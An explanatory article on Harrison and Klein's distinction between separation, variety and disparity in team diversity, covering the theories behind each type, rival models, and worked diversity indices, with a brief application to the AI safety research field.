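# Team diversity as separation, variety or disparity

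## What team diversity means and how the three types differ

Team diversity is the pattern of differences among team members in a feature they all have, such as age, training, opinion or pay. Management researchers have studied it since at least the 1980s, largely to learn whether diverse teams do better or worse than uniform ones, and they mostly treated it as a single quantity. Harrison and Klein (2007), in *What's the Difference?*, argued that there are three types. Separation means that members stand far apart on an issue. Variety means that they bring many kinds of knowledge. Disparity means that they hold very unequal amounts of something people value, such as money or standing. A team can have a lot of one type and very little of another, so a finding that variety helps teams doesn't show how separation affects them.

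### One attribute at a time

Harrison and Klein define diversity as how the members of a unit are distributed on one attribute they all have. The unit may be a team, a department or a company, and the attribute may be anything on which members can differ, such as length of service, ethnicity, conscientiousness, attitude to the task or pay. Describing a team as diverse is therefore incomplete without naming the attribute. For example, a team of eight economists aged between 25 and 65 is diverse in age but not in discipline.

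The definition also treats diversity as a property of the team, not of any one person. A lone economist among seven physicians differs from her colleagues, and a related line of research, relational demography, studies that kind of individual difference. But how much she adds to the team's diversity depends on the other seven. If three of them were economists instead, she would add no new discipline. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, made the same point about energy sources and species, arguing that diversity belongs to the whole system, although people in policy debates often attribute it to the single option they favour.

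### The missing maximum

Harrison and Klein wanted to explain why diversity research had produced very few findings that held up from one study to the next, even as the number of studies grew. Their search of two research databases found 19 diversity studies for 1988 and 134 for 2003. They cited a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies' results) in which Webber and Donahue (2001) found no dependable effect on performance or cohesion, either for job-related differences such as tenure or for others such as ethnicity and gender. Teams with wider pay gaps performed better in some studies and worse in others.

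Most researchers responded by looking for the conditions under which diversity helps or hurts. Harrison and Klein approved of that work but thought that part of the problem was how diversity was defined. Researchers usually defined a diverse team as, in effect, one whose members vary. With that definition, we can recognize a team with no diversity, because its members are all alike, but we can't tell what the most diverse team possible would look like. It can therefore be unclear which of two teams is more diverse.

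Suppose that a researcher records how many years of experience people have in three teams of eight, on a scale that runs from zero to seven:

- In one team, four members have no experience and four have seven years.
- In another, the members have zero, one, two, three, four, five, six and seven years.
- In the last, seven members have no experience and one has seven years.

Which team is most diverse in experience depends on why experience matters. If the concern is a rift between newcomers and veterans, it is the team split evenly between the two. If each year's intake learned different methods, it is the team with one person at every level of experience. If experience brings authority, it is the team with a single veteran, which has the steepest hierarchy. Each answer is reasonable, so three researchers could all study "diversity of experience" and rank the same teams in three different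 orders.

### Three hospital research teams

To separate the meanings, Harrison and Klein imagined three other teams, each with eight members studying how patients experience medical treatment in hospitals.

Half the members of Team S revere qualitative research, which relies on rich description and interpretation, and the other half disparage it.

Team V consists of eight people from different disciplines: a psychologist, a human factors engineer (someone who fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them), a microeconomist, a sociologist, an anthropologist, a linguist, a hospital administrator and a practising physician.

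One member of Team D is a renowned professor whose theories shaped the study of how patients and health workers interact. The other seven are getting their first experience of behavioural research.

All three teams are diverse, but in different ways. Team S's members disagree with each other, Team V's members bring a wide range of knowledge, and Team D has one member in charge of the others. Harrison and Klein expected such teams to have different outcomes. *How Smart Managers Make Diversity Work*, Texas McCombs' summary of a later talk by Harrison, describes variety as "the hero of diversity" and separation and disparity as the villains.

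### Where each type begins and ends

Separation describes how far apart team members' positions are on an attribute such as an opinion, belief, value or attitude. It is lowest when all members hold the same position, whatever that position is. A team of eight enthusiasts for qualitative research has zero separation, and so does a team of eight lukewarm sceptics. Separation is highest in Team S, where half of the members are at one extreme and half are at the other.

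Counting pairs shows why an even split gives the most separation. Eight people form 28 pairs, and with four people at each end, 16 of those pairs span the full length of the line. A five-to-three split has 15 such pairs, six to two has 12, and seven to one has only 7. A member of Team S who moves towards the middle also reduces the total distance, because they move away from three allies but closer to four opponents. A team with members at every point along the line therefore has only moderate separation, although many people would picture it as the most diverse in opinion.

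Variety is difference in kind, such as in professional background, field of training or outside sources of information. It is lowest when all members are of one kind and highest when each is of a different kind, as in Team V, where every member comes from a different discipline. If there are fewer kinds than members, variety is highest when members are spread evenly over the kinds available. The kinds are not points on a scale, so a linguist counts as no further from a physician than an economist does.

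Disparity is a difference in how much members hold of a valued resource, such as pay, prestige, authority or a research budget. It is a vertical distance between those who have much and those who have little, whereas separation is a horizontal distance between positions. Disparity is lowest when all members hold the same amount, however large or small, and highest when one member holds everything and the rest hold nothing. Team D comes close to the maximum because one person has nearly all of the eminence.

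When all members of a team are alike on an attribute, the team has no separation, variety or disparity, so it doesn't matter if a researcher hasn't decided which type is relevant. The three types diverge as differences between members grow. The three teams with different amounts of experience show how much the types diverge, with a fourth, uniform team added for comparison.

| Years of experience among eight members | Read as separation | Read as variety | Read as disparity |
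|---|---|---|---|
| All have the same | None | None | None |
| Four have none, four have seven | The maximum | Modest: two kinds where there could be eight | Middling: four members share all of it equally |
| One member at each level from zero to seven | Moderate | The maximum | Modest: the most experienced member has a quarter of the total |
| Seven have none, one has seven | Moderate | Small: two kinds, with seven members in one of them | The maximum |

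The evenly split team of eight in the table has the most separation possible if its two halves hold opposing opinions. If the halves differ in knowledge, the team has little variety, because the four members of each half know the same things. If they differ in rank, disparity is far from its maximum, because each person at the top has three equals. A manager who wanted "more diversity" and turned a uniform team into this one would get the most separation possible and only a little variety.

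The data alone don't determine which type of diversity a team has. Harrison and Klein stressed this for demographic attributes in particular, since the same differences in age or gender can count as separation, variety or disparity, depending on what the researcher thinks they do in a team. Two people of different ages might hold opposed values, know different things, or have different amounts of power. A researcher has to say which of these is meant before choosing a measure, because the measure will give one pattern of differences a higher score than the others.

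### Whether direction matters

The types also differ in whether it matters which end of the scale members are at. Separation is symmetric, so a team with two members who favour qualitative research and six who oppose it has the same separation as a team with six in favour and two opposed. Theories about separation usually make the same assumption, predicting that agreement is good for a team's cohesion whether everyone is in favour or everyone is opposed. One position may be right and the other wrong, but separation concerns only how far apart the members are.

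The categories that make up variety don't lie on a scale with two ends, so the disciplines in Team V could be listed in any order. Replacing the linguist with a historian would leave the team with the same amount of variety.

Disparity has a direction, because more of the resource is always better for the person who holds it. Suppose 10 per cent of the staff in one company earn a high salary and 90 per cent a low one, while in a second company the proportions are reversed. Separation is the same in both, because the gap between the two salaries and the lopsidedness of the split are the same, but disparity is higher in the first. If the high salary is ten times the low one, the well-paid tenth of the first company receives about 53 per cent of the payroll. The well-paid staff of the second company receive about 99 per cent, but they are nine tenths of the workforce, so the money is close to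 evenly spread. The few low-paid staff there may feel aggrieved, but disparity in this sense does not capture that, because it concerns how far a resource is concentrated in a few hands.

If the seven novices in Team D become eminent one at a time, separation in eminence rises until four members are eminent and four are not, then falls. Disparity falls each time another novice becomes eminent.

Readers from science policy or ecology may know "disparity" in another sense. Stirling divides diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly things are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other), so twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. AI researchers use "disparity" in his sense too. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*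 (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) adopts his terms to sort the measures that researchers apply to texts and language models. From here on, "disparity" means only inequality in a valued resource.

### The three types in AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems unlikely to cause harm, including harm from malicious misuse as well as from malfunction in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides the technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems already in use. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. By that definition, the field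 grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers at ten AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. A call to diversify this field could concern separation, variety or disparity. Beliefs about how dangerous advanced AI will be lie along a scale, so differences in them are separation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found two clusters of belief among 111 AI experts, few of them safety researchers. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Disciplines differ in kind and have no order, so differences in discipline are variety. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists projects from mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. Every researcher would like more status, grants and computing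 power, and the concentration of these is disparity. The same programme drew more than 800 applications for its 60 grants.

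## Why each type is expected to help or harm a team

Harrison and Klein expected separation and disparity to do mostly harm, and variety to do mostly good. They based this on older theories from psychology, economics and the study of organisations. Those theories describe quite different events inside a team, so Harrison and Klein thought it was a mistake to add the three types together.

### Separation: whom people like and trust

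People tend to like others who share their attitudes, which psychologists call similarity attraction. Agreement is pleasant and makes colleagues easier to predict. In Team S, the hospital team split over qualitative research, each member has three colleagues who agree with them and four who don't. Members will probably show early drafts to the three who agree. When one of the other four criticises a draft, its writer is more likely to suspect hostility to the whole approach than to look for the flaw.

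Social categorisation is a second source of trouble, because people sort themselves and others into groups and then favour their own. In *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour*, Tajfel and colleagues (1971) told schoolboys whether they had preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, then asked them to divide small sums of money between other boys. Each boy knew only which painter the recipients supposedly liked, and he could not give himself anything. The boys still tended to favour their own group.

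Under similarity attraction, any two members are less drawn to each other the further apart their views are. Categorisation requires a boundary between groups. Team S, split evenly between enthusiasm and contempt, has both the most distance between its members and an obvious boundary. A team whose members are spread across the whole range between those extremes has some distant pairs, but it is hard to tell where one camp ends and the other begins. Both theories therefore imply that the even split is the worst case.

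Schneider (1987), in *The People Make the Place*, argued that organisations attract people who resemble their members, select applicants who fit, and lose those who don't. Psychologists call this attraction-selection-attrition. For example, if two of Team S's sceptics resign and the team hires two enthusiasts, the number of opposed pairs falls from 16 to 12. Teams that suffered most from separation may have lost their dissenters before anyone surveys them, so a survey taken at a single moment can make separation look less harmful than it was.

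From these theories Harrison and Klein predicted lower cohesion, more distrust and personal conflict, and in the end poorer work.

### Variety: what the team can know

The case for variety starts from a principle in cybernetics, the study of control systems. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) argues that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as in the disturbances it has to counter. If six kinds of fault each need a different remedy, a controller with three remedies will fail on half of them. Similarly, patients' complaints about a hospital can come from confusing equipment, the way the hospital pays its staff, or words that patients and doctors understand differently. Eight physicians may miss all three causes, while Team V's engineer, economist and linguist would each recognise one.

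Information-processing theories explain how a variety of knowledge in a team can lead to better decisions. Members bring facts and methods, exchange them, and combine them into options that none of them had at the start. With more kinds of knowledge, they have more to combine, and someone is more likely to notice a mistake. Harrison and Klein expected variety to produce more creative work and better decisions. They also expected more disagreement about the task itself, which in these theories helps produce the benefit.

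The exchange of information is the step most likely to fail. Suppose that Team V must choose between two ways of improving care. Option A has eight advantages, and each of the eight members knows a different one. Option B has three, and everyone knows all of them. Before the meeting, each member sees one reason for A and three for B, so all eight prefer B. If they pooled what they know, they would see eight reasons for A and three for B, and would prefer A.

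Discussion may not correct the team's preference for B. Suppose each member has a 20 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one person knows then has a 20 per cent chance of coming up. A fact that all eight know has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 per cent, because it goes unmentioned only if all eight fail to raise it. On average the team will hear 2.5 of B's three advantages and 1.6 of A's eight, so B still looks better.

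Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave a problem of this kind to groups of four students, who had to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. Groups whose members had all read the full profiles usually picked the best candidate. Groups seldom did so when the researchers divided the information so that each member's share made another candidate look better. Variety gives a team the opportunity to decide well, but its members also have to share what they know.

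### Disparity: what members can win and lose

People judge what they have partly by comparing it with what others have. A junior researcher may be content with a small budget until a colleague on the same project receives ten times as much. Researchers call the resulting resentment relative deprivation. It can lead people to do less, to break rules they no longer consider fair, or to leave.

Economists have a more favourable account of unequal rewards. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) analyses workers who compete for prizes based on rank. A bigger gap between first and second prize gives each contestant more reason to work hard. But a contestant can also come first by making a rival do worse. If two researchers compete for one promotion and their employer compares only their scores, taking a point off the rival helps as much as gaining one. Tournament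 pay may therefore suit salespeople who work alone better than researchers who need each other's data.

Status affects who speaks. Group members expect more from people of high standing, so they let them speak longer and interrupt and challenge them less. A novice in Team D who notices an error in the professor's design has to weigh the chance of being right against the risk of annoying the person who will write their references, so saying nothing is often safer.

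These mechanisms help to explain why Harrison and Klein consider disparity greatest when one person holds everything. In a team of four eminent professors and four juniors, the professors could contradict one another, and the juniors would have several possible patrons. If there is only one professor among the eight, the other seven have reason to defer and nobody has the standing to object. They predict that such disparity leads to rivalry, resentment, less input from members and withdrawal.

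### One attribute read three ways

Because the mechanisms are so different, a researcher who measures tenure (length of service) has to decide which one they expect it to trigger.

Differences in tenure can be treated as separation, variety or disparity, and the choice changes which team counts as the most diverse, as it did for the three teams that differed in years of experience. They are separation if people who joined a hospital in the same period absorbed the same ideas about how it should be run, variety if each intake trained on different equipment and lived through different reorganisations, and disparity if long service gives people authority.

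*Making the Difference* (Page, 2007) gives an example in which similar tenure means similar knowledge. The United States Army has people of many backgrounds at every rank, but soldiers are promoted in a fixed sequence, so those of the same rank are mostly of similar age. The officers who advise one another on a decision therefore tend to have risen through the ranks together and to think alike. Page counts this as a loss of useful knowledge, but an officer who cared about cohesion could see it as a benefit.

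Gender can also be treated as separation, variety or disparity. With only two categories, an even split between men and women maximizes both separation and variety, so you can't tell from a team's composition which of the two is affecting the team. If men hold the power, disparity in a team of eight is greatest with one man and seven women.

Harrison and Klein proposed that researchers check whether tenure within each team is related to attitudes, knowledge or power. If long-serving members hold different attitudes from new ones but have no more authority, separation is the defensible way to interpret their differences in tenure.

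Researchers have to check within teams whether a difference in tenure reflects a difference in outlook. If a company's veterans all work in a cautious department and its newcomers in a daring one, tenure and caution will be closely related across the company. Yet veterans and newcomers within any one team might agree completely, and a difference in tenure would then be no evidence of a difference in outlook.

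Tenure could meet the criteria for more than one type of diversity. Veterans may have both distinctive opinions and most of the authority, so if a study found that tenure differences hurt performance, the result would not show whether differences in opinion or in authority were the cause. It would be better to measure both directly.

*Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 studies of what happens inside diverse teams. The studies that followed teams over weeks or months mostly found that demographic differences matter less as members get to know each other, while less visible differences, such as those in values, matter more. Demographics may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for less visible differences in a team's first week but a poor one by its third month.

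### When the types occur together

Real teams usually have some of each type, and Harrison and Klein offered several conjectures about the combinations.

Disparity can keep a team from using its variety. Suppose one member of Team V is eminent and the other seven are junior, and the juniors become half as likely to mention what only they know. In the earlier example, the average number of option A's advantages that the team mentions falls from 1.6 to 0.9. The team still has the same knowledge, and its score on an index of variety would be the same as before.

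Deferring to the most respected person on a team saves time and does little harm if that person also knows the most about the question. This condition is harder to meet in a varied team than in a uniform one, because the best-informed person changes with the question. A professor may be the right person to follow on how nurses talk to patients but the wrong one on how payment rules affect the length of a hospital stay. The team would have to defer to different people as the subject changed, but reputations don't usually shift with the subject.

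High separation can also stop a team from using its variety. Members speak up, but their opponents discount what they say. A sceptic in Team S dismisses a finding from patient interviews as just what the other camp would say, even if the finding is correct and new.

A little separation may do some good, however. A team that agrees on everything has little reason to look for more evidence, whereas mild disagreement makes members explain their reasons, which may bring out facts that only one of them knew. In *The Paradox of Diversity*, Muldoon (2018) makes the stronger claim that diversity benefits whole societies partly through the discomfort it creates, and he opposes attempts to remove that discomfort by building a broader "we". Harrison and Klein's conjecture is narrower, and it leaves open how much separation is too much. The limit probably depends on how much members already trust each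 other.

### The exchange with Scott Page

Page's article argues for variety in how people represent a problem and in their heuristics, the methods they use to search for a solution. Suppose two engineers want to speed up an assembly line. One thinks of splitting a task in two, and the other thinks of reordering the tasks. The firm can try either idea or both, so two ideas give it three options. If all the ideas can be combined, three ideas give seven options and n ideas give 2ⁿ − 1.

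Page also proved, with the economist Lu Hong, that a randomly chosen team will almost always beat a team of the best individual problem solvers under four conditions. The problem must be hard enough that nobody always solves it alone. Everyone must have some relevant skill. For any answer short of the best one, someone must be able to improve on it. The teams must be fairly large and come from a large pool. The random team wins because the best individuals tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places.

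For forecasts, Page uses an exact identity in which the squared error of a group's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If the true figure is 6 and two people guess 4 and 10, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean guess is 7, with a squared error of 1, which equals the average of 10 minus the guesses' variance of 9. Page's own example is seven experts' predictions of the 2005 draft of American football players, where the average squared error was 137.3, the variance 102.9 and the squared error of the combined prediction 34.4.

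Variance measures how far apart positions on a line are, so by Harrison and Klein's definitions this arithmetic is about separation, even if the forecasts differ because the forecasters know different things. It doesn't contradict Harrison and Klein's expectation that separation does harm. Distrust can harm a team that has to agree on one answer through discussion, but someone can average seven forecasts without the forecasters ever meeting.

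Klein and Harrison replied in the same issue with *On the Diversity of Diversity* (2007), objecting that workplaces are messier than Page's frameworks and that he had narrowed diversity to knowledge, heuristics and perspectives. His argument covers variety but offers little on separation or disparity. It also assumes that members are heard equally. In the assembly-line example, the firm gets its third option only if both engineers speak and are taken seriously.

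Page had conceded part of this. He called his results theoretical rather than empirical, and he warned that people who put their own identity group's basic preferences first may lose sight of the organisation's goals. He also held that diverse people must interact to produce the largest gains. But his theorems assume that they already interact well, and most of Klein and Harrison's concerns are about whether a team's members will do so.

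### Faultlines

Harrison and Klein define diversity one attribute at a time. Lau and Murnighan (1998) pointed out in *Demographic Diversity and Faultlines* that how attributes line up with each other also matters. A faultline is a division that appears when several attributes split a team into the same few subgroups.

In an aligned version of the hospital team, the four members who favour qualitative research are all social scientists and newcomers, and the four who oppose it are all clinicians and veterans of the hospital. An argument about interviews is then also an argument between professions and between veterans and newcomers, and no member shares any of these three attributes with someone on the other side.

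In the crosscut version, each of the eight members has a different one of the eight (2 × 2 × 2) possible combinations of the three attributes. Each person shares two attributes with three colleagues, one attribute with three others, and none with just one colleague, compared with four in the aligned team. A clinician who dislikes interviews can hear the case for them from another clinician.

Every attribute splits four to four in both versions, so any index that measures one attribute at a time gives them identical scores. Some experiments support the prediction that crosscutting helps. Reinert and colleagues cite studies, mostly of student teams that researchers had assembled, in which faultlines did not necessarily do harm when another feature of the team cut across the subgroups.

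The three attributes in this example are also of different types. Differences in views on method are separation, differences in profession are mainly variety, and veterans may have more authority, which would be disparity. Faultlines make it harder to study any type by itself, because the three types vary together when the attributes are aligned.

### The categorisation-elaboration model

The most serious challenge to the typology was published three years before it. In *Work Group Diversity and Group Performance*, van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan (2004) proposed the categorisation-elaboration model. They argued that any difference can both divide people and inform them, and rejected the idea that some differences do one and some the other.

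Diversity helps a team through elaboration, in which members exchange, discuss and combine information relevant to the task. Elaboration is more likely when the task calls for it and members are able and motivated to do it. Diversity can also lead members to sort each other into groups, which is more likely when the categories match how people actually cluster, make sense in the situation and come easily to mind. Sorting does harm only when members feel that their group is under threat and become biased against the others, because they then stop listening and elaboration suffers.

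Suppose Team V has worked well for a year when the hospital announces that it will cut posts for non-clinical staff. The physician and the administrator may now seem to belong to one camp and the six researchers to another. Their disciplines have not changed, but the differences between them now divide the team. In Team S, by contrast, an existing division could become useful. If the team has to design a study that both camps will accept, their opposition becomes a source of information, because each side knows the weak points of the other's methods better than anyone.

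On this model, we cannot predict the effect of diversity from its type. A manager would therefore try to prevent bias and encourage elaboration whatever the differences, instead of seeking variety and avoiding separation. van Knippenberg, Nishii and Dwertmann (2020), in *Synergy from diversity*, complain that organisations focus mostly on preventing discrimination and exclusion, and do less to gain the benefits that diversity could bring. van Knippenberg and Hoever (2017), in *Team diversity and team creativity*, conclude from a review of the evidence that the model is useful for understanding when diverse teams are more creative and when they are not.

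#### How well studies have tested it

The model's central claim is that the social and informational sides of teamwork affect each other, so a test has to examine both and the connection between them. Reinert and colleagues checked whether studies published since 2004 had done this. They narrowed more than 105,000 search results to 163 articles reporting 172 studies, which averaged about 85 teams per study and just under six people per team. They then coded whether each part of a study took the connection into account.

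| Part of the study | Share that included an interplay of social and informational processes |
|---|---|
| General introduction | 43 per cent |
| Theoretical argument | 55 per cent |
| Model that the researchers proposed | 22 per cent |
| Measurement | 23 per cent |

These parts did not match in 87 per cent of the studies. Researchers often argued that bias disrupts the exchange of information but measured only one of the two.

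Among studies that included both sides, even the most common design, which Reinert and colleagues found in 13 of them, fell short of a formal test. Researchers using this design examined whether diversity improved the exchange of information more in teams with a good climate, such as high trust, than in teams with a poor one, and mostly found that it did. But they took the climate as given and did not examine whether diversity had helped to produce it. All but one of the 13 studies used teams that already had a history together, so the climate may have formed long before the research began.

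A few studies tested whether diversity affects a team's social relations, which then affect how it handles information and, in turn, its results. One found that diversity affected creativity through open communication and then elaboration. Another found no effect of diversity on performance through cohesion and then learning. Some researchers treated a team's habit of reflecting on its own work as a result of diversity, while others treated it as something a team needs before diversity can help.

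The model is plausible, but these gaps leave its full form largely untested. The typology's conjectures about combinations need the same kind of evidence, so the gaps don't count in its favour.

#### What a defender of the typology can answer

The two positions partly agree. Harrison and Klein also denied that an attribute has a fixed effect, which is why they interpreted tenure in three ways, and they welcomed research into the conditions under which diversity helps. A defender of their typology can accept everything that the categorisation-elaboration model includes about threat and motivation and still insist that researchers specify a pattern of diversity. Categorisation may be strongest when a team splits into two equal camps, while the supply of information may be greatest when all members differ. If so, a researcher who tests both processes with one index of "diversity" will misjudge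 at least one of them.

Disparity provides another argument for distinguishing the three types of diversity. A novice may keep quiet because a professor controls their career, without seeing the professor as part of a rival group or feeling any bias. This still reduces elaboration, the exchange and discussion of information within the team. A model that attributes harm to categorisation can describe this result but needs another mechanism to explain it.

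This defence makes Harrison and Klein's theory more like the categorisation-elaboration model. If a little separation may stimulate debate, and disparity may be harmless when status tracks expertise, then their predictions also depend on circumstances. The two theories still differ on whether variety alone can divide a team. Researchers could test this by assembling teams whose members have different disciplines but similar opinions and equal standing, and then putting the disciplines under threat, as the hospital's job cuts did. The categorisation-elaboration model implies that bias could still appear. If it did, Harrison and Klein could not attribute it to hidden separation or disparity, and they would have to add a condition to their prediction that variety helps.

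## How the indices work, shown on the same teams

To test whether variety alone can divide a team, researchers must measure separation, variety and disparity separately. A diversity index is a formula that turns the distribution of an attribute in a team into one number. Harrison and Klein recommended two indices for each type of diversity.

The indices' differences are easiest to see on the three eight-person teams, whose members vary in years of experience. Team A is split evenly between members with zero years and members with seven, Team B has one member at each year from zero to seven, and Team C has seven novices and one veteran.

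In the formulas below, n is the number of members, xᵢ is member i's score, m is the team's mean score, k is the number of categories, and pᵢ is the share of members in category i. The lowest and highest possible scores are l and u. The sign Σ means a sum over all members or all categories.

| Index | Type | Formula | Range | Scale it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (SD) | Separation | √(Σ(xᵢ − m)² / n) | 0 to (u − l)/2 | Interval |
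| Mean Euclidean distance | Separation | Σᵢ √(Σⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² / n) / n | 0 to (u − l)/√2 | Interval |
| Blau's index | Variety | 1 − Σpᵢ² | 0 to 1 − 1/k | Categories |
| Entropy (Teachman's index) | Variety | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ | 0 to ln k | Categories |
| Coefficient of variation (CV) | Disparity | SD / m | 0 to √(n − 1) | Ratio |
| Gini coefficient | Disparity | ΣᵢΣⱼ∣xᵢ − xⱼ∣ / (2n²m) | 0 to 1 − 1/n | Ratio |

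An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary starting point, like temperature in Celsius. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which means none of the thing measured, as with pay or years of service. A team can reach the upper limits in the table only if it can form the most extreme pattern. For example, a team of seven can't split into equal halves, so its SD is always a little below (u − l)/2.

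### Distance between positions

The SD is based on each member's distance from the team's mean. In Team B the mean is 3.5 years, and the squared distances from it add up to 42. Dividing by eight gives 5.25, and the square root of that is 2.29. In Team A every member is 3.5 years from the mean, so the SD is 3.5, which is half the length of the scale and the highest value possible.

Mean Euclidean distance compares members with each other instead of with the mean. For each member, the formula averages the squared distances to everyone in the team, including that member, and takes the square root. It then averages the results across the team. A member of Team A is seven years from four people and zero years from the other four, which gives √(4 × 49 / 8), or 4.95. All eight members have the same result, so the team's score is also 4.95.

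Team A has the most separation on both indices, but the order of Teams B and C depends on the index. By SD, Team C is slightly more spread out than Team B (2.32 against 2.29). By mean Euclidean distance, Team B is more spread out (3.16 against 2.98). The order changes because the two formulas take the square root at different points. In Team C, the veteran's root-mean-square distance from the others is 6.55 years, while each novice's is only 2.47. Mean Euclidean distance averages these eight figures, so the veteran's gets one eighth of the weight. The SD takes the square root only at the end, after averaging, which gives the veteran's large distances more weight.

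Solanas, Selvam and colleagues (2012) point out in *Some Common Indexes of Group Diversity* that researchers have not settled on one definition of mean Euclidean distance either. One alternative averages the gaps between pairs of members without squaring them. By that measure, two members are on average 4 years apart in Team A, 3 years in Team B and only 1.75 years in Team C, which makes Team C far less spread out than Team B.

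The plain gaps are the natural choice if two people's liking for each other falls steadily as their views diverge, while squaring makes more sense if small differences hardly matter and large ones are very harmful. Neither pattern follows from the theories of similarity attraction that Harrison and Klein relied on. The choice matters because most real teams fall somewhere between uniform and evenly split, where the indices give different results.

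### Number of kinds

Blau's index is the chance that two random draws from the team produce people of different kinds. The draws are made with replacement, so the same person can come up twice. If every level of experience counts as a separate kind, two draws from Team B match only when they pick the same person. The chance of that is one in eight, so Team B scores 0.875. Team A has two equally common kinds and scores 0.50. In Team C, most pairs of draws produce two novices, so it scores 0.22.

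Entropy comes from information theory. Each kind has a surprise value, ln(1/p), where p is its share of the team, so rarer kinds have larger values. Entropy is the average surprise over the team's members. In Team B each kind makes up one eighth of the team, so every member has a surprise of ln 8, and the entropy is 2.08. Team A has an entropy of 0.69 and Team C 0.38. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret, the number of equally common kinds that would produce the same entropy. That number is eight for Team B, two for Team A and about one and a half for Team C.

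Both indices put Teams A, B and C in the same order, but they can disagree on other teams because entropy gives more weight to rare kinds. A team of six physicians, one economist and one linguist has a Blau score of 0.41 and an entropy of 0.74. A team of four physicians and four economists scores 0.50 and 0.69. The team with three disciplines is therefore more varied by entropy but less varied by Blau's index. If one linguist is enough to catch a misunderstanding that everyone else would miss, entropy fits the theory better. But if lone specialists tend to be ignored, Blau's index may better predict the team's performance.

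Both indices depend on the researcher's categories, whether or not those categories are sensible. If a researcher sorts years of experience into "zero to three" and "four to seven", Team B's Blau score falls from 0.875 to 0.50, the same as Team A's, even though the people on Team B haven't changed. The same problem arises with disciplines when someone has to decide whether microeconomics and macroeconomics are one field or two.

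### Shares of the total

The CV is the SD divided by the mean. Team C's SD is 2.32, but its mean is under one year because seven of its eight members have zero years, so its CV is 2.65, the highest value possible for eight people. Team A has a larger SD but also a much larger mean, and its CV is 1.00. Team B's CV is 0.65.

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between pairs of members, including each member's zero gap with themselves, divided by twice the mean. When a team has only two levels of a resource, the Gini equals the better-off members' share of the resource minus their share of the headcount. The veteran in Team C has all of the experience and is an eighth of the team, so the Gini is 1 − 0.125, or 0.875. In Team A, half of the members have all of the experience, so the Gini is 0.50. Team B's Gini is 0.375.

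The two indices are close relatives. Wei, Allen and Liu (2015), in *Disparity in organizational research*, give one formula that covers both:

D = (ΣᵢΣⱼ∣xᵢ − xⱼ∣ʳ / 2n²)^(1/r) / m

This is the Gini coefficient when r = 1 and the CV when r = 2. The only difference is that the CV squares the gaps between members before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

Wei and colleagues also list properties that an index of disparity should have. The minimum, the maximum and the direction follow from Harrison and Klein's definition. Converting pay from dollars to cents should not change the index, and moving money from a richer member to a poorer one should lower it. For instance, if four people earn $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, and $800 passes from the best paid to the worst paid, the Gini falls from 0.25 to 0.13. Merging two teams with identical pay distributions should also leave the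 index unchanged.

Unlike the SD, the CV and Gini have all of these properties if a member can hold none of the resource. If four people on a team earn $1,000 and one earns $9,000, the SD is $3,200 and the Gini is 0.49. If four earn $9,000 and one earns $1,000, the SD is still $3,200 but the Gini is 0.17.

Here are all six indices for Teams A, B and C, with the highest score in each row in bold.

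| Index | Team A: four at 0, four at 7 | Team B: one at each level | Team C: seven at 0, one at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | **3.50** | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| Mean Euclidean distance | **4.95** | 3.16 | 2.98 |
| Blau's index | 0.50 | **0.875** | 0.22 |
| Entropy | 0.69 | **2.08** | 0.38 |
| CV | 1.00 | 0.65 | **2.65** |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.375 | **0.875** |

Team B, which is the most varied, has the least disparity of the three.

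### What happens when the index doesn't match the type

Suppose that variety of experience makes teams better, and that a researcher measures it with the SD. A uniform team has an SD of zero and one kind of experience, Team B has an SD of 2.29 and eight kinds, and Team A has an SD of 3.5 and only two kinds. Performance would rise steadily with variety, but plotted against the SD it would rise and then fall, purely because of the choice of index. The researcher might then wrongly conclude that moderate diversity is best.

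This kind of mismatch seems common. *Let's Fix Diversity Measurement for Continuous Variables*, a preprint that reviews 95 papers on age or tenure diversity and team performance, reports that most hypotheses were about variety while most measures reflected separation. It proposes a new index that would capture variety without sorting people into age bands.

Researchers can also make the mistake of measuring separation with Blau's index, which is meant for variety. If they treat each answer to an opinion question as a category, a team split evenly between 0 and 7 scores 0.50. A team split evenly between 3 and 4 also scores 0.50, although its members nearly agree. The SD is 3.5 for the first team and 0.5 for the second.

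For disparity, Wei and colleagues discuss a study by Greer and van Kleef (2010), who rated group members' power from 0 (powerless) to 4 (extremely powerful) and used the SD to measure power disparity. In a team of eight, the SD is highest, at 2, when four members score 4 and four score 0. It is only 1.32 when one member scores 4 and seven score 0. The CV ranks these teams in the opposite order, at 1 for the even split and 2.65 for the team with one powerful member. Researchers who use the SD could therefore class a team with one dominant member as fairly equal.

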